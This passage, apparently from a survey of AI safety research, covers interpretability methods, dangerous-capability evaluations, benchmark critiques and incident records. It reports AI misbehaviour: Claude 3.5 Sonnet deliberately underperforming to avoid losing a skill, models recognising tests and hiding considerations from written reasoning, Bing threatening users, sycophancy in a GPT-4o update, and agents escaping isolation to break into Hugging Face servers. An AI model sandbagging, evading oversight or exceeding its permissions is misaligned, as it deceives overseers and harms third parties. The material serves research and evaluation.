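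These scores measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Someone using a deception feature to catch lies would need to know this, because the feature might respond to only some kinds of lie.

Researchers tested whether features affected the model's output by fixing a feature at an artificial value while the model ran. One feature responded to many kinds of programming error, including a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its value while the model processed correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they lowered it for faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. Raising a feature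 for flattery made the model extravagantly praise a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses".

These interventions are much better evidence than labels alone. But many set a feature to five to ten times the highest value seen in ordinary text. They show that a feature can produce a behaviour, but are weaker evidence that it does so at normal levels.

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but a model needs such concepts simply to understand stories and news. They said they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety. They also thought they had probably missed most of the model's features, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. They had no direct measure of success, because the loss measures how accurate and sparse the reconstructions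 are, not whether people can understand the features.

### Tests against simpler methods

A practical way to judge SAEs is to compare their performance on a useful task with that of tools that need less compute. The main alternative is the linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights so that the total separates labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A probe finds a correlate of the label, which may be enough for a monitor as long as the correlation holds in new situations.

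Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on different sets of requests with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test items were harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

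Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fit them and did well on similar examples, but it was clearly worse than a linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost relevant information.

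SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting. The team corrected this before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their apparent successes with SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, each came from a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

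*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variation. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result makes the 65% explained for Claude 3 Sonnet much less reassuring.

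These results are strong evidence that current SAEs do not produce a complete or accurate list of a model's concepts. The case against using SAEs to explore is weaker, because a linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has those for a goal they do not yet suspect the model has. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but still expected SAEs to help in investigating puzzling behaviour.

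### The turn to practical interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems, with measurable tasks to check its progress. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when these fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July that he no longer expected a full explanation of models, but that imperfect knowledge of a model's thinking could still help if developers combined it with other safeguards.

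Within empirical research on models' internal workings, the aim shifted from explaining networks for their own sake to improving results on a chosen task. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time workers take the newer approach.

Other researchers still want full explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find what is going wrong. It also reports progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, partly by training networks in which most connection weights are zero. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so demanding early practical results could rule out the most important discoveries.

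*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, adds that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal. But the parameters were set through training rather than designed by an engineer, and an explanation of billions of them might be too large for anyone to hold in mind. The pragmatists' best argument is that testing a method on a task shows early on when it isn't working. Researchers had no such warning for much of the period when they were putting so much effort into SAEs. The argument's weakness is that a method may score well on today's tasks by relying on a correlate that fails in a more capable model.

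### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey published a method called circuit tracing. They replaced parts of the model with a trained substitute that used sparse features instead of neurons, then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features on a single prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps.

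For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Until this test, the graph was only a hypothesis, because the substitute model it described might have reached the same answer by another route. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph explained a single prompt.

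### Verbalisable representations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts a model is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For activations h, it then calculates

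softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own conversion from activations to token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

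The ant direction might have contained some of the answer "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The researchers' most useful experiment on correlates and causes used eight passages that did not name the language they were written in. When the passage was in Spanish, the lens detected "Spanish" about equally often whatever the model's task was. The researchers then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

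| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The same readout therefore caused some of the model's behaviour but was only correlated with the rest. The model evidently used information about Spanish stored elsewhere to write the language fluently. A researcher could not have told these cases apart by only observing the readout.

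The directions that the lens identifies account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but seem very important for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the brain's "global workspace", which, in one theory, makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

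The lens is useful in safety testing. In some tests, it produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that the scenario was artificial. Removing these representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick" even when the model's answers looked ordinary.

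Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these words would be enough. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and some of its readouts make no sense to people. A harmful habit could also become as automatic as writing Spanish, and might then bypass these representations.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to inspect than their internal computation. In 2025, researchers generally regarded it as useful but unreliable evidence. More than 40 of them, from several companies and institutes, called monitoring it a promising but fragile opportunity. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that affected its answers, the hints appeared in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Circuit tracing showed a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's explanation of how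 it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but its internal computation combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

The 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues gave reasons both to use a model's written reasoning and to doubt that it is complete. Suppressing the representations found by the lens harmed a model's mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so the model seems to rely partly on the written steps to reach its answer. But the lens also revealed strategic considerations and suspicions of being tested that the model had not written down.

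## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a company needs to know whether the model could enable serious harm, whatever the reasons for its behaviour. Dangerous-capability evaluations test this directly. Many of the questions in these empirical tests came from conceptual work. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced machines would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and by early 2023 testers were checking whether language models could earn money and copy themselves to new computers.

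Over the next two years, such tests became a routine part of releasing a frontier model. In 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for dangerous uses of GPT-4, and the team that became METR found that an early version was ineffective at spreading on its own. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help with biological or nuclear weapons and to report the results to the government (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). Britain and the United States set up institutes to run their own tests, and companies wrote policies that tied safeguards to test results. Few safety papers at the large conferences deal with dangerous capabilities, but companies publish many results in the reports that accompany new models.

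### The parts of an evaluation

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial from January 2024 that shows how such a test works. The test starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how an AI system would help them. OpenAI considered someone looking for information about known biological threats, and set aside the possibility that a model could help invent new ones.

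Testers then need a task that stands in for part of the harm. For OpenAI's test of GPT-4, biosecurity specialists wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological threat, and experts scored the written answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, a step researchers call elicitation. OpenAI taught the participants to get good answers from GPT-4 and gave the biology experts among them a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

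The human baseline is what people achieve without the model. Of the 100 participants, 50 were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use only the internet. Without this comparison, testers could mistake information that anyone can find online for a new danger.

Finally, a threshold marks the result that should cause concern. OpenAI set its threshold at an accuracy score of 8 out of 10, but admitted that nobody knew how much scores would have to rise to matter in practice.

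### Two studies of biological risk

Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. Only the experts had the version that did not refuse requests, so their larger gain doesn't show that expertise helps people use a model.

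In a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton and colleagues had researchers play attackers and gave them seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work each, to write an attack plan. The researchers worked in 12 teams of three, with three teams for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023.

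Eight experts rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack must be feasible in both respects. A plan rated 9 and 1 would therefore score 3, rather than the 5 given by an ordinary average.

Plans by teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that existing language models could not help plan a biological attack, but Walsh (2024) disputed how far the study could support such a conclusion.

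There are good reasons to doubt the result. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the scores of the teams that used it partly reflect its safeguards. The comparison group had only four teams, and the teams' own skills seemed to matter more than the models did. Of three extra teams, the two with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15. The other extra team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, came first, but mainly because they read the academic literature carefully. The experts also did not formally discuss that team's plan, and such discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

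A year later, another RAND publication reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that these models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They gave examples of the models' guidance, which show what a model can explain but not whether a user would succeed with it.

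### Agents at work

Other tests give a model tools and leave it to act on its own. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, covers offensive hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation (gaining resources and spreading without human help), and the model's awareness of its own situation. The models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan over many steps. They were not close to succeeding at most self-proliferation tasks. Without hints, they generally failed to notice opportunities to change the computer systems they were running on.

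Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the full programme of tests in March 2024. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported some early warning signs. When an agent failed a self-proliferation task, they estimated how much information a human expert would have to supply for it to succeed. This estimate is more useful than recording only that the agent failed, because an agent that needs one small hint is much closer to being dangerous than one that needs help at every step.

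METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, concerned a different threat, that AI could speed up AI research so much that people couldn't make the results safe in time. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. The researchers compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared.

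With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested ideas much faster than people, but gained less from extra time. The fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds, because people who spend their first hours reading the code have made little progress by then, and dividing by their low score gives a large ratio. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which much real research lacks.

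### Safetywashing

Many other safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with automatic scoring. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such benchmarks measure safety or only how capable a model is. If larger models score higher just because they are larger, a company can present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

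Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They took results from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models. Across 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With no ties, this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

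ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Higher scores always mean greater safety in the table, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

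| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
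| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic, so a model can become better at recognising right and wrong without behaving better. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

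One objection is that a benchmark that fails this test can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, which holds capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues reply that limits on how a benchmark should be used rarely last once it is popular. They point to a bias benchmark whose creators included some questions, with a correlation of 76.8%, only as a control. They say Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

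Their criticism of scalable oversight is weaker, because a model's score on QuALITY does not measure whether a method of supervising it works. QuALITY is a reading test, so more capable models do better on it. Khan and colleagues took their debate questions from it, but they measured whether debate helped a judge who had not read the story.

A property that improves with capability may still matter a great deal for safety, since a model that gives fewer false answers causes fewer accidents. The correlation suggests only that such a property needs less special research, provided the trend continues in stronger models. The paper's data do not fully support its conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. The paper showed that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, but it did not test whether theory helps researchers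 find dangers worth measuring, a use that Ren and colleagues accept.

The charge of safetywashing largely doesn't apply to tests such as WMDP, because they openly measure a dangerous ability and a developer can't improve the result just by making the model more capable.

### Time horizons

Individual tests soon become too easy for new models. In 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, a measure meant to track progress for longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

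Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They included the seven from RE-Bench. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers fitted this curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. If h is 60 minutes, β is 0.86 and the logarithms are natural, the model succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% time horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% ones.

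METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of test tasks to 228 and found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Model | 50% time horizon in January 2026 estimates | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
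| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected these estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those, so the times for the other 26 were estimates.

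METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one way of correcting for uncertain task lengths would cut the 50% time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then increased steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small rise in difficulty below 30 minutes may explain some of the fast growth in horizons after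 GPT-4.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the subjects of these tasks were public. A company could therefore raise its model's score, even by accident, by training on similar work. A reader replied that the exponential trend also rested on six years of earlier models and on other sets of tasks. This reply defends the trend well, but is a weaker defence of any single model's score.

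The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in software, the human completion times come from people new to a project. On some of METR's own programming problems, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for five hours.

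### Novices in a laboratory

The early biological studies measured written answers and plans, but someone who writes a good plan can still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical work, run in summer 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests.

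Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Of the three tasks, growing cells had the highest success rate, with 68.8% succeeding with the models and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

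These results make a very large effect unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one that matters. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants may also not have used the models effectively. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

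Studies of computer-based tasks cannot answer this question because they don't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks.

Companies have not waited for a conclusive trial. About a week before the laboratory work began, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected the idea of waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

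### Why a failed test proves little

Completing a dangerous task under fair conditions shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may not have brought the ability out. The software around a model can also affect the result. When METR moved to a new testing system, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks, and o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes.

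Chance also affects the results. METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). But an attacker who could recognise a success might try hundreds of times.

The hardest problem is sandbagging, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines as intentional underperformance that hides a model's true capabilities, often to avoid further oversight. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering others normally. That December, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and left a document for it to find, which said that its developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored well. The model deliberately gave wrong answers. The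 scenario was contrived, so the result doesn't show how often models sandbag.

To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of AI systems at work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 11 papers on whether models understand themselves and their situation, including whether they are being tested, and nine on sandbagging, but only six on tests for biological and chemical weapons.

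Testers have some ways to deal with models that hide abilities or recognise tests. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then found that further training on a few good examples often restored it. This method needs good examples, which may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. Developers can also look inside a model for signs that it has identified a possible test, as Anthropic did with the Jacobian lens. More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, but they need stronger isolation, because agents in badly configured evaluations have already attacked real computers.

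## Records of failures and misuse in use

Safety testers look for dangerous behaviour before a model is released, but some failures appear only in real use. The field's founders had little evidence of such failures. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced a public record of them in 2020, gave three examples of serious harm, only one from before 2015. These were a stock market "flash crash" in 2010, a fatal collision between an autonomous car and a pedestrian in 2018, and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error in 2019.

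### Auditing commercial products

AI ethics researchers were auditing commercial products well before ChatGPT. In an audit, outsiders run a product on examples they choose and compare its mistakes across groups of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three systems that classify a face in a photograph as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first showed that existing test sets could hide high error rates on darker faces. In two widely used sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A system that misclassified 20% of darker faces and 1% of lighter ones would have a total error of only 3.6% on the second set, compared with 10.5% on a balanced one. They therefore collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by skin type using a scale from dermatology.

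| System | Error on all faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

The Face++ results show why it was worth looking at sex and skin type together. The system made almost no mistakes with darker-skinned men, so a comparison by skin type alone would have made the problem look about half as large.

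All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that total error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%.

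This is good evidence, though not proof, that naming a company can change its product. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The other three companies could also have tuned their systems to official portraits like those in the audit, which are easier to classify than blurred images from security cameras.

### What an incident database counts

An auditor knows how many faces a system processed and how many it got wrong, and so can calculate an error rate. Incident databases cover far more kinds of harm, but they usually can't be used to calculate a rate because they don't record how many cases a system handled in total.

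The best-known record of AI failures and misuse is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case, but it needs at least one published report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether to accept it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) define an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. Near harms include Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors keep a separate category for dangers that have not yet led to an event.

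Many cases are hard to divide into separate incidents. In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits, and some of their children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the harm began or ended, or whether to record one incident or one for every family. A chatbot that makes the same mistake with thousands of users raises a similar difficulty.

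The database still grew quickly. It held more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote, and 1,200 by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news in many languages, and it recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The OECD's total is so much higher because its software searches more widely than the database's editors do.

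A rising count does not mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count combines. In a simple form,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

The 2024 count of recorded harms was 1.56 times the 2023 count. If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22% if use doubled that year, but rose by 25% if use grew by only a quarter. Nobody has good figures for use or for the share recorded, so the count can't show whether harms per use rose or fell.

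An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how fragile the numbers are. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But their estimate of the number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, apparently because three of the 2025 entries each summarised many cases. One of these three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

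News coverage also affects which harms become entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that students and employees who use AI against the rules have reason to hide it, and that harms without a single triggering event seldom appear. The editors do accept some harms to society as a whole, but a database of events is poorly suited to detecting the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh described.

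### The record at the end of 2024

The most famous misbehaviour by a language model before 2025 came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days of its launch in February 2023, it had threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed very long conversations and limited each one to five turns.

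Companies began to report deliberate misuse a year later. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used language models for translation, research, fixing code and drafting phishing messages, and the companies saw little that the groups could not have done with other tools. In May, OpenAI described five covert propaganda campaigns, none of which had reached a large audience through its models. By October, it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year.

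These reports include cases that outsiders could not have found, but only those the company detected and chose to publish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that a company that spends more on detection will find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one. The reports also record a change in the kind of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

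Fraud and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, did more visible damage. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary election. Sexual deepfakes of real people, made without their consent, were also common. Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed about 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most of the misuse needed little technical skill.

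Very little of this resembles the scenarios of Omohundro or Bostrom. The face classifiers failed from lack of ability and had no dangerous goal. The deepfake software did what its users wanted. Bing's chatbot came closest, since it made threats that nobody had asked for. But it had no means of carrying them out, and a machine of the kind Bostrom feared would have hidden its hostility. The record fitted the concerns of AI ethics better, which strengthened the ethics researchers' case in their dispute with safety researchers over priorities. But it was weak evidence against the early scenarios, because those concern systems far more capable than any in use at the time.

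### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version praised absurd business plans and encouraged users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's manner, but the results of automated tests and user trials were good, and the company had no release test for sycophancy.

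Experiments had already shown that training on human approval can produce sycophancy, and Christiano had warned in 2019 about systems that improve a measurable target at the expense of the target's purpose. The GPT-4o update is a clear case of this on a very large scale, but unlike the failures he feared most, it was easy to notice and reverse.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an internal research model got around both restrictions. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and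 datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

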